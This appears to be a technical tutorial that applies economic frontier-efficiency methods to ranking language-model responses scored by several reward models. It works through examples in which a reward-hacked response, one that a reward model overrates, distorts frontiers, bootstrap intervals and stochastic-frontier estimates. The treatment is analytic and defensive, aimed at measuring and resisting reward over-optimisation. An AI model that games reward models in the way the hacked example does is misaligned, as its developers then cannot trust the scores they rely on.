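| 8 | 1.7 / 2.0 / 2.8 | 2.5 / 3.4 / 6.3 |

These figures are only a rough guide because they ignore constants. With two rewards, neither method loses any information by this measure. With eight, a group of 64 gives about as much information as three to six observations would in a correct parametric model. Data envelopment analysis does better in the table, but this advantage holds only if the true set of possibilities is convex.

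The true effective sizes are probably smaller, because the formulas assume that units close to the frontier are reasonably common. Simar and Wilson note that convergence is slower when such units are rare, and excellent responses usually are. Using fewer rewards helps. If a developer reduces five rewards to three by averaging models that measure the same quality, the effective size of a group of 16 rises from 3.0 to 6.3 with the free disposal hull.

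This error matters when comparing scores between prompts or between language models, because the comparison requires the frontier to be in the right place. Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem, since the error has the same direction in every group. The error matters less to a developer who has to send one of 16 texts and doesn't need to know about better texts that the model never wrote.

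An analyst can estimate the bias in an average score by splitting the units at random into two halves, scoring each unit against its own half, and measuring how much the average rises. The six responses in the example can be split into two groups of three in ten ways. The average data envelopment analysis score across all ten splits is 0.958, compared with 0.915 when all six responses form one reference set. With two rewards, κ is 2/3, so halving the group multiplies the bias by 2^(2/3), or 1.59. The rise of 0.044 should then be 59% of the original bias, which makes that bias about 0.074 and the corrected average 0.84. Six responses are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the correction applies to the average, not to any one response.

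### Errors in the rewards

Data envelopment analysis and the free disposal hull both assume that every observed combination of rewards is attainable. If a reward model overrates a response by chance, the frontier shifts outward to include it.

Suppose 16 responses all have a true quality of 6, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Every response should get a frontier score of 1. But the largest of the 16 errors averages about 1.77, so the frontier is at about 7.77 and a response with no error scores 0.77. With 100 responses, the largest error averages about 2.51 and the score falls to 0.71. Collecting more responses reduces sampling error but raises the frontier further above the true quality.

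Scoring the same text again doesn't usually reveal a reward model's error, because the model normally gives a text the same score each time. The error is fixed for each response and varies between responses. A developer can detect it only by comparing the reward with another judgement, such as a second reward model's score or human ratings. Stochastic frontier analysis instead assumes a distribution for the errors.

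### Dependence on the other responses

Even with a fixed set of rewards, a response's score depends on which other responses are in the group. The table shows how data envelopment analysis scores change if the developer removes one of the three frontier responses.

| Response | All six | Without H | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.963 | 1 | 1 | 0.963 |
| B | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
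| D | 0.759 | 0.767 | 0.818 | 0.759 |
| E | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.818 | 0.833 |
| H | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |

H lowers the scores of A and D, as before. B also lowers the scores of A, D and E, and C lowers E's score. Removing A, D or E wouldn't change any other score, because none of them helps define the frontier.

Whether a group contains a response like H depends partly on chance. If the language model produces one in 20 attempts, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 96% chance. A larger group therefore improves the estimate of the frontier in one respect and worsens it in another.

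H doesn't affect the other scores in the free disposal hull, but a response that both reward models overrate would. If a seventh response, X, is poor but gets rewards of (12, 12), B's score falls from 1 to 0.5 and D's from 0.833 to 0.417.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data and recalculating the result each time. The simplest version draws n units with replacement from the original n. This works for many statistics, such as a mean, but not for a frontier.

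In a group of 16, the response with the highest reward from a given model appears in 64% of bootstrap samples, and the highest reward in those samples is exactly the same as before. If the developer asked the language model for 16 new responses, an exact repeat would be very unlikely, and the new maximum might well be higher, which cannot happen in a bootstrap sample. According to Simar and Wilson, the simple bootstrap is inconsistent here, so even unlimited data would not make its results correct.

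Simar and Wilson's 1998 remedy is to smooth the estimated distribution of shortfalls before drawing from it, so that simulated units don't pile up on the frontier. It assumed that shortfalls have the same distribution everywhere along the frontier, and a 2000 version relaxed this assumption. Simulations supported both versions, but neither came with a proof of consistency. Kneip and colleagues provided a consistent version in 2008, but it also requires smoothing the frontier and is hard to compute.

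Their other method, subsampling, draws only n^δ units each time, with δ between 0 and 1. With 16 responses and δ = 0.7, each sample has 7 draws. The top response on a given reward now appears in only about 36% of the samples, so the frontier varies more realistically. To estimate the gap between the full-sample frontier and the true one, the analyst takes the gap between the subsample and full-sample frontiers and multiplies it by (7/16)^κ, because a larger sample has a smaller error.

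Reliable results depend heavily on the subsample size. Simar and Wilson give a procedure for choosing it from the data and report that the best size is often well below n/2. For a group of 16 responses, that leaves only a handful per subsample, so bootstrap intervals are more practical for reference sets of hundreds.

These intervals also measure only sampling error. They are computed as if H's 10 on reward 1 reflected real quality, so resampling responses cannot show that the reward model was wrong.

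### Partial frontiers

Partial frontiers are designed to leave some units outside. In *New developments in frontier models for objective assessments*, Fusco (2017) describes the aim as a frontier near the upper boundary that takes account of extreme observations but resists their influence if they are suspicious.

The order-m frontier, which Cazals and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares a unit with the best of m units drawn at random instead of with the best of all. For responses with a constant input, the expected distance is

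λₘ(o) = E[ max over the m draws j of ( min over i of yᵢⱼ / yᵢₒ ) ]

where i runs over the rewards. The inner minimum is the largest factor by which response o could multiply its rewards and still be matched by j on all of them. The frontier score is 1/λₘ(o). A score above 1 means that the response does better than the expected best of m draws.

With m = 2, we can calculate the score by hand. For D, the inner minimum is 0.25 for H, 0.6 for C, 0.75 for A, 0.8 for E, 1 for D itself and 1.2 for B. If we draw two responses with replacement, the kth-smallest of these six values is the larger of the two with probability (2k − 1)/36. The expected distance is therefore

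(1 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.75 + 7 × 0.8 + 9 × 1 + 11 × 1.2)/36 = 0.933

and D's score is 1/0.933, or 1.07.

The order-α frontier uses a cut-off instead of an average. The distance λ_α(o) is the largest λ for which more than a fraction 1 − α of the reference set has rewards of at least λyₒ. With α = 0.75 and six responses, at least two must reach that level, so λ_α is the second-highest of the six values. For D, λ_α is 1.

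| Response | Free disposal hull | Order-m, m = 2 | Order-m, m = 2, without H | Order-α, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| B | 1 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| C | 1 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| D | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| H | 1 | 1.36 | – | 1.25 |

B ranks first under both methods, but H is only 2% behind under order-m. Removing H leaves the order-α scores unchanged but lowers the order-m scores, because the random draws no longer include H, which is usually easy to beat. Adding poor responses to a group would therefore raise every response's order-m score.

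A partial frontier reduces an extreme response's effect on the other responses' scores, but it leaves the extreme response at or near the top. When X, which both reward models overrate, joins the group, B's order-m score falls by 32%, while its free disposal hull score falls by 50%. X scores 1.89, about twice B's new order-m score of 0.95.

H does even better when the analysis uses differences instead of ratios, as Bradley-Terry rewards require. Along the direction (1, 1), H lies 2.67 points beyond the order-m frontier with m = 2, ahead of C at 2.25, A at 1.78 and B at 1.69. Fusco's thesis also proposes a benefit-of-the-doubt model that is directional and robust to outliers, and applies it to health services in Italian regions. Such a model would suit the scale of the rewards, but the same caution applies to responses outside its frontier.

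Partial frontiers have a clear advantage in small samples. For a fixed m or α, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) however many rewards there are, and Simar and Wilson confirm that the standard bootstrap works. This is possible because the target is easier to estimate, since the order-m score measures how a response compares with the best of m new attempts, not with the best the language model could ever do. As m grows, the two targets converge and the error again shrinks slowly with sample size.

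Economists also call the order-α frontier a "quantile frontier", which can be misleading. Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou (2022), in *Partial frontiers are not quantiles*, show that it need not leave a share α of the data below it and 1 − α above. In the example, four of the six responses lie beyond the 75% frontier, rather than a quarter of them, because the percentage refers to how much of the reference set matches a response on every reward at once, and few responses match another on all of them. In the paper's simulations the order-α frontier did relatively poorly, especially at low quantiles, though Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou expect it to be robust at high ones such as 90% or 99%.

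Dai and colleagues also point out that studies with partial frontiers usually assume no noise and count the whole gap between a unit and the frontier as shortfall. Leaving out some extreme units limits the damage from large errors, but doesn't estimate how much of any gap is error. Their preferred alternative fits a curve to the full sample, penalises points above and below it unequally, and allows for both noise and shortfall. The models they compare have only one output, so a developer would first have to adapt them to several rewards.

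### Detecting outliers

An analyst can also use a partial frontier to find suspicious units. Analysts usually calculate order-m scores for several values of m, such as 25, 50 and 100, and plot the percentage of units outside the frontier. This percentage falls as m increases. Simar and Wilson suggest choosing the m at which a set share, such as 5%, remains outside, or the m at which the curve flattens. Units still outside at the chosen m are extreme and may be outliers.

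This is hard to do with a small group. An undominated response with no exact duplicate scores above 1 at every finite m, although the excess shrinks as m grows. At m = 10, B still scores 1.06 and H 1.04. The developer therefore has to decide how far above 1 a response must score to count as outside the frontier. Also, 5% of a group of 16 is less than one response.

Larger samples don't always give a clear answer either. *Cognitive and non-cognitive efficiency gaps between private and public schools* (2025), a study of Latin American schools, looked for a break in the share of schools beyond the order-α frontier, removed the schools this identified and repeated the analysis. For non-cognitive outcomes in public schools, the break came at an α of about 89%, with 9% of schools beyond the frontier. For private schools, it came at an α of about 21%, with around 70% of schools beyond the frontier,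 and it is hard to regard that much of a sample as outliers.

The more basic difficulty with responses is that these methods flag unusual rewards, whatever their cause. In the example, both partial frontiers put B further outside than H, so a rule that discarded the most extreme response would remove B, the balanced one. It is safer to use these methods to choose which responses a person should read. If the developer finds a fault in H and discards that response, they need to rescore the others.

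### Resampling the reward models

Bootstrapping and order-m both resample the units but keep every output, so they don't help when there are many outputs. In *Enhancing the Benefit of the Doubt model through 'Ensemble-DEA'*, Aparicio, Kapelko and colleagues scored 27 European Union countries on 72 indicators of sustainable development. The ordinary benefit-of-the-doubt model gave every country a score of 1, and so did bootstrapping and order-m. In the order-m version they describe, the draws come only from countries that do at least as well on every indicator as the country being scored. With 72 indicators, the only country that qualifies may be the one being scored. A developer should check that the software draws from the whole group, as in the calculation above.

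Their alternative resamples both countries and indicators. Each sample contains 27 draws from the countries, with replacement, and eight indicators chosen at random. The number eight comes from a rule of thumb that there should be at least three times as many units as inputs and outputs combined. The program solves the ordinary model in each sample, then averages each country's results over the samples that include it. After 50,000 samples, Sweden came first and Romania last. Sweden was on the frontier in 98.1% of the samples that included it and would have had to raise its indicators by only 0.05% on average. Romania was on the frontier in 24.9% and would have had to raise its indicators by 11%.

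For six responses, the same rule gives one reward per sample. If we keep all six responses in each sample, H needs no improvement on reward 1 but needs eight times its score on reward 2. Its average factor is 4.5, the worst in the group. B has the best, at 1.50, followed by A at 1.96, D at 2.00, E at 2.05 and C at 2.17.

This is the only method in this section that puts H last. But it also puts C, which has the highest score on reward 2, below D, which B dominates. With only one reward per sample, there are no weights to choose, and the average treats both rewards as equally important. The method avoids the problem with H by giving up the flexible weighting that was the reason for using data envelopment analysis.

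Using more rewards per sample restores some flexibility but also brings back the problem. For a group of 16, the rule allows four rewards per sample. Suppose there are eight reward models and a response has the highest score on one of them because of an error. That model appears in half of the samples, and the response scores 1 in all of them.

### Allowing for a range of errors

Robust optimisation replaces each number with a range and finds the lowest score a unit could receive within those ranges. In data envelopment analysis, this means assuming the worst values for the unit being scored and the best values for the other units. Since all the values are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, the analyst can limit how many of a unit's inputs and outputs may be.

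In *Robust Multiplier Data Envelopment Analysis Under Data Uncertainty*, Hatami-Marbini, Arabmaldar and Hosseinian-Far tested this on seven university departments with three inputs and three outputs. They allowed errors of up to 5% and compared each ranking with the rankings from 5,000 simulated data sets. Average agreement was 52% with no protection and 91% when the budget let about 2.3 of the six variables reach their extremes. With full protection, which let all six reach their extremes, agreement fell to 29%, making the rankings less stable than with no protection.

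A second version allows for correlated errors, which might arise when several reward models share the same base model. Agreement rose from 61% with no protection to a peak of 97%, then fell to 63% at full protection. However, Hatami-Marbini and colleagues estimate how errors move together from correlations in the observed data, and correlations between rewards would also reflect real differences in quality. The simulations also use the same 5% limits as the model, so high agreement shows that a ranking is stable under those errors but doesn't establish that the ranking is correct.

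The six responses show why stability isn't enough. Suppose every reward could be wrong by up to 5% and the budget allows them all to be wrong at once. In the worst case, a response's own weighted sum falls by 5% while its rivals' sums rise by 5%. Scores inside the frontier are therefore multiplied by 0.95/1.05, which takes A to 0.871, E to 0.694 and D to 0.687. B drops to 0.987, but C and H stay at 1.

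B leaves the frontier once the possible error exceeds 4.3%, while H remains until it exceeds 11% and C until it exceeds 14%. H's lead on reward 1 is too large for small errors to remove, whereas B has closer rivals. A uniform range of errors thus favours H, the hacked response, over B, the balanced one. A developer could set a wider range for less trustworthy rewards, such as those of unusually long responses, but would need evidence of how large the errors are. For Bradley-Terry rewards, the range should be in points rather than percentages, because the size of 5% of a reward depends on the scale's arbitrary zero.

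## Estimating a stochastic frontier

Robust optimisation requires knowing in advance how large the errors in the rewards are. Stochastic frontier analysis estimates their size from the rewards by assuming that noise and shortfall have differently shaped distributions.

### Noise and shortfall in one reward

For one prompt and one reward model, the model is

rᵢ = β + vᵢ − uᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward of response i, β is the frontier, vᵢ is noise and uᵢ is shortfall. In economics β is usually a function of a firm's inputs, but with a constant input it is a single number. Noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_v. Shortfall follows a half-normal distribution, which we get by drawing from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_u and ignoring the sign. Small shortfalls are therefore the most common, and the average is about 0.80σ_u. A response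 can lie above the frontier if its noise is positive and larger than its shortfall.

Economists usually apply this model to the logarithm of output. A Bradley-Terry reward is already the logarithm of a strength, so a developer can use it directly. Adding a constant to every reward changes only β.

The usual way to estimate β, σ_u and σ_v is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed rewards most probable. Write εᵢ = rᵢ − β for the residual, which economists call the composed error because it equals vᵢ − uᵢ. Kumbhakar, Parmeter and Zelenyuk (2018), in *Stochastic Frontier Analysis: Foundations and Advances*, give its density as

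f(ε) = (2/σ) φ(ε/σ) Φ(−λε/σ), with σ² = σ_u² + σ_v² and λ = σ_u/σ_v

Here φ is the standard normal bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The factor with Φ lowers the right side of the bell and raises the left. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ln L = −n ln σ + Σ ln Φ(−λεᵢ/σ) − Σ εᵢ²/(2σ²)

and a computer searches for the three values that maximise it.

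An older method, based on moments, makes it easier to see how the model separates noise from shortfall. Let M₂ be the average squared deviation of the rewards from their mean and M₃ the average cubed deviation. In a large sample,

M₂ = σ_v² + 0.363σ_u²
M₃ = −0.218σ_u³

Noise is symmetric, so it does not affect M₃. The analyst gets σ_u from M₃ and then σ_v from M₂. If both standard deviations are 1, M₂ is 1.363 and M₃ is −0.218, so the skewness coefficient, M₃/M₂^1.5, is about −0.14. Separating noise from shortfall depends entirely on this skew, which is so slight that a histogram would look almost symmetric.

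### When the skew has the wrong sign

If M₃ is positive, no value of σ_u matches it. The maximum-likelihood estimate of σ_u is then zero, so the frontier is the average reward and every difference between responses counts as noise. Economists call this the wrong skewness problem.

On reward 1, the six responses deviate from the mean by 2, 0, −3, −1, −2 and 4. The cubes of these deviations add up to 36, with 64 coming from H, the hacked response, and −28 from the other five. Because the sum is positive, the deviations are skewed in the wrong direction and the estimated shortfall is zero. On reward 2 the cubes add up to zero, so the estimated shortfall is zero there too.

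Six responses are far too few for this method, and larger groups often fail too. *Inferences From Cross-sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models* (Simar and Wilson, 2010) shows that a correctly specified model can produce samples skewed in the wrong direction even when shortfall is present. With both standard deviations at 1, the chance of this under a normal approximation is roughly 40% for a group of 16 responses, 30% for 100 and 4% for 1,000. A developer would therefore need to pool many prompts, giving each its own frontier but assuming the same σ_u and σ_v for all.

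Pooling doesn't help if the skew comes from reward hacking, because more data only makes M₃ more certain to have the wrong sign. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and hacking adds 3 points to one response in 20, regardless of its quality. This adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 3³ = 1.15 to M₃, which rises from −0.22 to 0.94. Even a bonus of 1.8 points would make it positive.

The model also fails if the quality of responses is normally distributed, because the rewards are then symmetric and the model treats real differences in quality as noise. The half-normal assumption implies that most responses are close to the best the language model can do, which seems doubtful for hard prompts. A truncated normal distribution allows the most common shortfall to be above zero, but adds a parameter to estimate.

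Economists disagree about whether a wrongly skewed sample is a sign that the data have some special structure or just bad luck in sampling, according to Papadopoulos and Parmeter (2023) in *The wrong skewness problem in stochastic frontier analysis*. Kumbhakar, Parmeter and Zelenyuk lean towards the second view. They object to the common habit of trying other distributions or data sets until the skew has the expected sign, because this biases the final estimates. They report Simar and Wilson's advice to keep the model and use bootstrap methods to show the uncertainty. *Mixed Frequency Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026) lists several recent attempts at a solution, so the question is still open. The first view deserves more weight for rewards than it might for farms, since reward hacking is a known cause of long right tails. A developer who finds positive skew should therefore read the highest-scoring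 responses before changing the model.

The opposite failure can occur when M₃ is so negative that the estimate of σ_u implies a negative σ_v². Analysts then usually set σ_v² to zero and count the whole gap as shortfall, as data envelopment analysis does.

A negative M₃ may still be due to chance, so the analyst should test whether σ_u is above zero. Because σ_u cannot be negative, the 5% critical value for the likelihood-ratio test is 2.706 instead of the usual 3.841. In simulations, Simar and Wilson (2005), *Estimation and inference in cross-sectional, stochastic frontier models*, found that this test performs well, while the Wald test, a common alternative, performs very poorly. *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2020) recommends checking the skewness first and then testing the tails of the two distributions.

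### The expected shortfall of one response

The estimates of σ_u and σ_v describe the responses as a group. Economists at first thought it was impossible to split an individual residual into inefficiency and noise, and a survey published in 1980 called this the method's main weakness. Kumbhakar and Lovell recount that audiences in Washington and Moscow spotted the mistake that winter. This led to a formula for the split in *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function* (Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues, 1982).

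Given a residual ε, the shortfall follows a normal distribution cut off at zero. Before the cut, that distribution has mean μ* and standard deviation σ*:

μ* = −εσ_u²/σ²
σ*² = σ_u²σ_v²/σ²

The expected shortfall is the mean after the cut:

E[u | ε] = μ* + σ* φ(μ*/σ*) / Φ(μ*/σ*)

Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and a response lies one point below the frontier, so ε = −1. Then σ² = 2, μ* = 0.5 and σ* = 0.71. The ratio μ*/σ* is also 0.71, and at that value φ is 0.311 and Φ is 0.760. The expected shortfall is 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.311/0.760, or 0.79. The remaining 0.21 of the one-point gap is the expected effect of noise.

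To get a frontier score between 0 and 1, we can take the expected value of e^(−u):

E[e^(−u) | ε] = e^(−μ* + σ*²/2) Φ(μ*/σ* − σ*) / Φ(μ*/σ*)

For ε = −1 this gives 0.51. With a Bradley-Terry reward, it estimates the response's strength as a fraction of the frontier's.

Both numbers are very uncertain. A 95% prediction interval for the shortfall runs from 0.04 to 1.97, so the response could be almost on the frontier or nearly two points below it. Scoring more responses improves the estimates of β, σ_u and σ_v, but Schmidt and Sickles (1984), in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, point out that uncertainty about any one response remains because there is still only one noisy reading of it. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the three estimates. Simar and Wilson (2005) found that such intervals have very poor coverage when used as confidence intervals.

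The formula never gives a shortfall of exactly zero. With both standard deviations at 1, a response two points above the frontier still has an expected shortfall of 0.32. But the expected shortfall always falls as the residual rises, so a response that gains four points by reward hacking moves up the ranking as it would under the raw reward.

### Several rewards as several outputs

The model so far uses one reward, but a distance function can include several by treating them as separate outputs of the same response. *A primer on the theory and practice of efficiency and productivity analysis* (Orea and Zofío, 2017) explains how to turn this function into a regression. The distance to the frontier can't be the dependent variable because it isn't observable. But doubling every output must double the distance function, so the analyst can move one output to the left side of the equation and include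 outputs on the right only as ratios.

With two rewards, a constant input and the simplest functional form, known as Cobb-Douglas, the regression is

ln r₁ = β − b ln(r₂/r₁) + v − u

Rearranging gives

(1 − b) ln r₁ + b ln r₂ = β + v − u

The left side is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean, and b is the same for every response, so the regression estimates a fixed set of weights.

Logarithms require positive rewards, and the result depends on where the rewards' zero point is set. Exponentiating the rewards first avoids both problems, and the left side then becomes the ordinary weighted sum (1 − b)r₁ + br₂. The table shows the least-squares results for the six responses in each case.

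| Form | Weights on rewards 1 and 2 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms of the rewards | 0.63 / 0.37 | B, A, D, E, C, H |
| Rewards without logarithms | 0.48 / 0.52 | B, C, A, H, E, D |

C is second in one ranking and second to last in the other. The first even puts C below D, which B dominates.

Neither pair of weights reflects what users value, because neither method uses data on their preferences. Least squares chooses b to minimize the variance of the combined score across responses. If two rewards are uncorrelated, the one that varies more gets the lower weight, even if its variation reflects real differences in quality. Maximum likelihood also takes the skew into account.

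The functional form can also give the frontier the wrong shape. With equal weights, a Cobb-Douglas frontier through B, at (6, 6), also passes through (12, 3). Their midpoint, (9, 4.5), lies above the frontier, so the model rules out mixtures that data envelopment analysis would allow. Kuosmanen, Johnson and Saastamoinen (2015), in *Stochastic Nonparametric Approach to Efficiency Analysis*, call this a serious problem when units produce several outputs. The more flexible translog form, which adds squares and products of the logarithms, has the same defect.

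A more basic objection is that the regression has only one noise term per response, which raises or lowers all its rewards together and leaves their ratios accurate. H's error is in reward 1 alone, so it distorts the ratio r₂/r₁, which enters the regression as if it were accurate.

### Several reward models as repeated readings

If the reward models all predict the same quality, it makes more sense to treat them as repeated measurements. Economists do this with panel data, in which they observe each firm in several years. Here the reward models take the place of the years:

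rᵢₖ = βₖ + vᵢₖ − uᵢ

Response i has one shortfall, uᵢ, and each reward model k adds its own noise. The frontier βₖ can differ between models because their zero points may differ. If the noise is independent and has the same variance for all K models, averaging the residuals across models reduces the noise variance to σ_v²/K, and the formula from Jondrow and colleagues applies to the average residual.

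With K = 4 and both standard deviations equal to 1, averaging reduces the noise variance σ_v² from 1 to 0.25. For an average residual of −1, μ* is then 0.8 and σ* falls from 0.71 to 0.45. The expected shortfall rises from 0.79 to 0.84, and the 95% interval narrows to [0.11, 1.68].

| Average residual | Expected shortfall, one reward model | Expected shortfall, four reward models |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
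| +1 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| −1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| −2 | 1.11 | 1.60 |

The estimates are further apart with four models because each average is more reliable, but their order does not change and matches that of the plain averages.

This holds in general. If model k has its own noise variance σₖ², the values in the formula become

1/σ*² = 1/σ_u² + Σ 1/σₖ²
μ* = −σ*² Σ εᵢₖ/σₖ²

All responses to the prompt have the same σ*, so they differ only in the last sum, which weights each reward by its precision, 1/σₖ². If the responses also share a common frontier, their ranking is the same as by the precision-weighted average of their rewards, which reduces to the plain average when the variances are equal.

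In the example, the plain average puts B first. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in reward 1 and 1 in reward 2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and C comes first with 7.0 and H last with 2.8. If the standard deviations are swapped, H comes first with 8.2. Stochastic frontier analysis therefore still uses fixed weights, but it estimates them, and a wrong estimate of which reward model is noisier can put the hacked response first.

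A developer who only wants the best response to one prompt gains nothing from the frontier, because a precision-weighted average leads to the same choice. The expected shortfall is more useful when the developer needs to know how far a response falls below the frontier, or wants to compare responses to prompts with different frontiers.

With panel data, Schmidt and Sickles's method can avoid assuming a distribution for noise or shortfall. It averages each unit's residuals and measures how far that average lies below the highest one. In the example, the shortfall is 0 for B, 0.5 for A, C and H, and 1.5 for D and E. With few reward models, though, the highest average is likely to be partly luck, which makes the other shortfalls too large.

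A developer with two reward models can also check the assumption that both measure the same quality with independent noise. If it holds, the scores covary only because they share a shortfall, so their covariance should be positive. In the example it is negative, so the developer should not treat the two models as repeated readings with independent noise.

### Shared, skewed and uneven errors

A positive covariance doesn't prove that the readings are sound, because reward models can also share errors. If every model overrates long responses, a long response gets a bonus from all of them:

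rᵢₖ = βₖ + sᵢ + vᵢₖ − uᵢ

The shared error sᵢ and the shortfall uᵢ enter the model together as sᵢ − uᵢ, so adding more reward models with the same bias improves the estimate of that difference but does not separate the two. Kumbhakar, Parmeter and Zelenyuk describe the same problem for firms. In the simple panel model, every lasting difference between firms counts as inefficiency, including differences in circumstances that managers can't control.

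Shared errors also limit the benefit of using more models. Suppose each model's noise has a variance of 1 and the noise of any two models has a correlation of 0.5. The noise in the average of K models then has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/K. Averaging four such models reduces noise as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones, and adding more models never reduces it further than two independent ones would. To find the correlation, the developer needs data from outside the set of reward models, such as human ratings.

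William Greene's "true" panel models take the opposite approach to lasting differences. They attribute whatever is constant for a unit to its circumstances and count only the part that varies as inefficiency. For rewards, this would discard the response's quality, which the developer wants to measure, because quality is the same whichever model scores the response.

The noise may not be symmetric either. A reward model that occasionally gives a good answer a very low score, perhaps because of unusual formatting, produces a long left tail that looks like shortfall. Kuosmanen and colleagues suggest checking the fourth moment of the residuals as well as the third. They take skewed residuals with tails no heavier than normal as strong evidence for a frontier. Heavy tails suggest a problem with the data or the model.

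Uneven noise affects comparisons between prompts. Suppose σ_u is 1, and σ_v is 0.5 on a factual question and 2 on a request for a poem. A response three points below the frontier has an expected shortfall of 2.40 on the first prompt and 0.98 on the second. If σ_v does differ this way, the adjustment is useful, because assuming the same σ_v for both prompts would overstate the poem's shortfall.

### Sensitivity to the assumptions

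Economists have often found that the choice of shortfall distribution matters little. Kumbhakar, Parmeter and Zelenyuk cite a study of 123 American electricity companies in which four distributions gave similar average inefficiencies, and the rank correlations between the scores they produced ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. They explain that with normal noise the ranking follows the residuals, so the choice of distribution can change the ranking only by changing the estimated frontier. If the frontier is a single constant, the choice cannot change the ranking.

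*Technical efficiency and inefficiency* (2019), however, examines a case in which the analyst assumes an exponential distribution for inefficiency, when it actually depends on other variables and takes only a few distinct values. The estimated efficiencies, and even the rankings, could then be entirely wrong. Something similar would happen with a language model whose responses are either correct or badly wrong, with the chance of each depending on the type of prompt.

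In *Stochastic Frontier Meets Breakdown Frontier*, Acerenza and Rosas (2026) ask how wrong the assumed distributions could be before a conclusion fails. They measure the error by the largest gap between the assumed and true density curves, with one gap for noise and another for inefficiency. For each pair of gaps, they calculate the lowest efficiency consistent with the data.

The data come from 43 rice producers in the Philippines. For an observation with the median residual, the estimated efficiency was 0.835 with a truncated normal or exponential distribution and 0.803 with a half-normal one. Under the half-normal model, the conclusion that efficiency was at least 0.70 held for errors of up to 0.096 in the noise density, provided that the inefficiency distribution was exactly right. When the inefficiency density could also be off by 0.10, the conclusion was not robust to any error in the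 noise density. Under the other two models, it still held for errors of up to 0.043. These errors are differences in the height of density curves, not percentages, so they are mainly useful for comparing conclusions.

A developer could use the same method to check a claim such as "this response has at least 70% of the frontier's strength". But the calculation takes the estimated frontier as given, so it wouldn't detect that hacked responses had moved the frontier or that the reward models shared a bias.

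The choice of variables to include in the frontier is also uncertain. A developer pooling prompts, for example, might let the frontier depend on difficulty, topic and length. *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors* (Makieła, 2026) uses Bayesian model averaging, which estimates models with many combinations of variables and weights each model by its probability given the data. The study compared a version with a shortfall term to one with ordinary normal errors in 27 simulated scenarios, each with 500 observations and 100 repetitions. Both versions identified the right variables about equally well. The shortfall term made more difference to the estimates of the variables' effects and of their probability of belonging in the model, mainly when σ_u was four times σ_v.

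Makieła also applied the method to production in American states, where 27 candidate variables gave about 134 million possible models. The best model dropped 11 variables. Its efficiency ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the full model's ranking but a Kendall correlation of 0.88, so about 6% of pairs changed order. For a developer choosing between the top two responses, a reversal of that pair could matter more than the high overall correlation.

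### StoNED

Stochastic nonparametric envelopment of data, or StoNED, combines a frontier shaped like that of data envelopment analysis with the error term of stochastic frontier analysis. Kuosmanen (2006), in *Stochastic Nonparametric Envelopment of Data*, introduced it to avoid having to choose a formula for the frontier. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a curve through the middle of the data by least squares. The curve can have any shape that never falls as inputs rise and never gets steeper.
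2. Estimate σ_u and σ_v from the second and third moments of the residuals.
3. Raise the curve by the average shortfall, 0.80σ_u, to get the frontier.
4. Calculate each unit's expected shortfall with the formula from Jondrow and colleagues.

If the first step allows no unit to lie above the curve and the analyst counts all the residuals as shortfall, the result is ordinary data envelopment analysis with variable returns to scale. Without that restriction, every unit influences the frontier, so a single extreme unit affects it less.

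Kuosmanen tested the method on 100 simulated firms with one input and one output. The true values of σ_u and σ_v were 0.6 and 0.3, and the estimates were 0.574 and 0.250. Estimates of individual shortfalls were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 with the true values, even though the simulated data met the method's assumptions.

With one reward and a constant input, the curve in the first step is just the average, so StoNED adds nothing to the basic model. Kuosmanen and colleagues extend it to several outputs with a directional distance. Let yᵢ be the rewards of response i and g the chosen direction. With a constant input, the first step is

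minimise Σ eᵢ²
subject to eᵢ = wᵢ·yᵢ − aᵢ, aᵢ − wᵢ·yᵢ ≤ aₕ − wₕ·yᵢ for every h, wᵢ·g = 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0

Each response has its own weights wᵢ, as in data envelopment analysis. The inequalities make the straight pieces fit together into one convex frontier.

For the six responses and the direction (1, 1), the best fit is a single straight line, with weights of 0.48 and 0.52 for every response. A bend would have to raise the middle of the curve above its ends, but D and E pull the middle down. The ranking is therefore the same as with the fixed weights that least squares gave for the rewards without logarithms. The remaining steps give expected shortfalls of 0.24 for B, 0.39 for H and 0.74 for D. With more responses the frontier might bend, and the weights would then vary along it.

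StoNED still makes strong assumptions. The true frontier must be convex, and the second step usually assumes half-normal shortfall and normal noise, so wrong skewness remains a problem. The version for several outputs also assumes that each response's noise and shortfall move all its rewards together in the direction g, so it cannot represent an error in one reward model alone, such as the one that affected H.

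Kuosmanen and colleagues also describe a panel version that needs no distributional assumptions but assumes that a unit's shortfall stays constant over time. They consider it ideal for repeated experiments under controlled conditions, which are rare in economics. Scoring the same text with several reward models comes close to those conditions, because the text does not change between scores. But the noise in the scores must also be independent across models, which is unlikely if the models were trained on the same preference data.

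## Selecting responses when reward models disagree

The usual way to choose a response by score is best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them and sends the one with the highest score. This finds good responses when the score is accurate, but it also favors responses that the score overrates. With several reward models, this risk depends largely on how the developer combines their scores.

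### Reward over-optimisation

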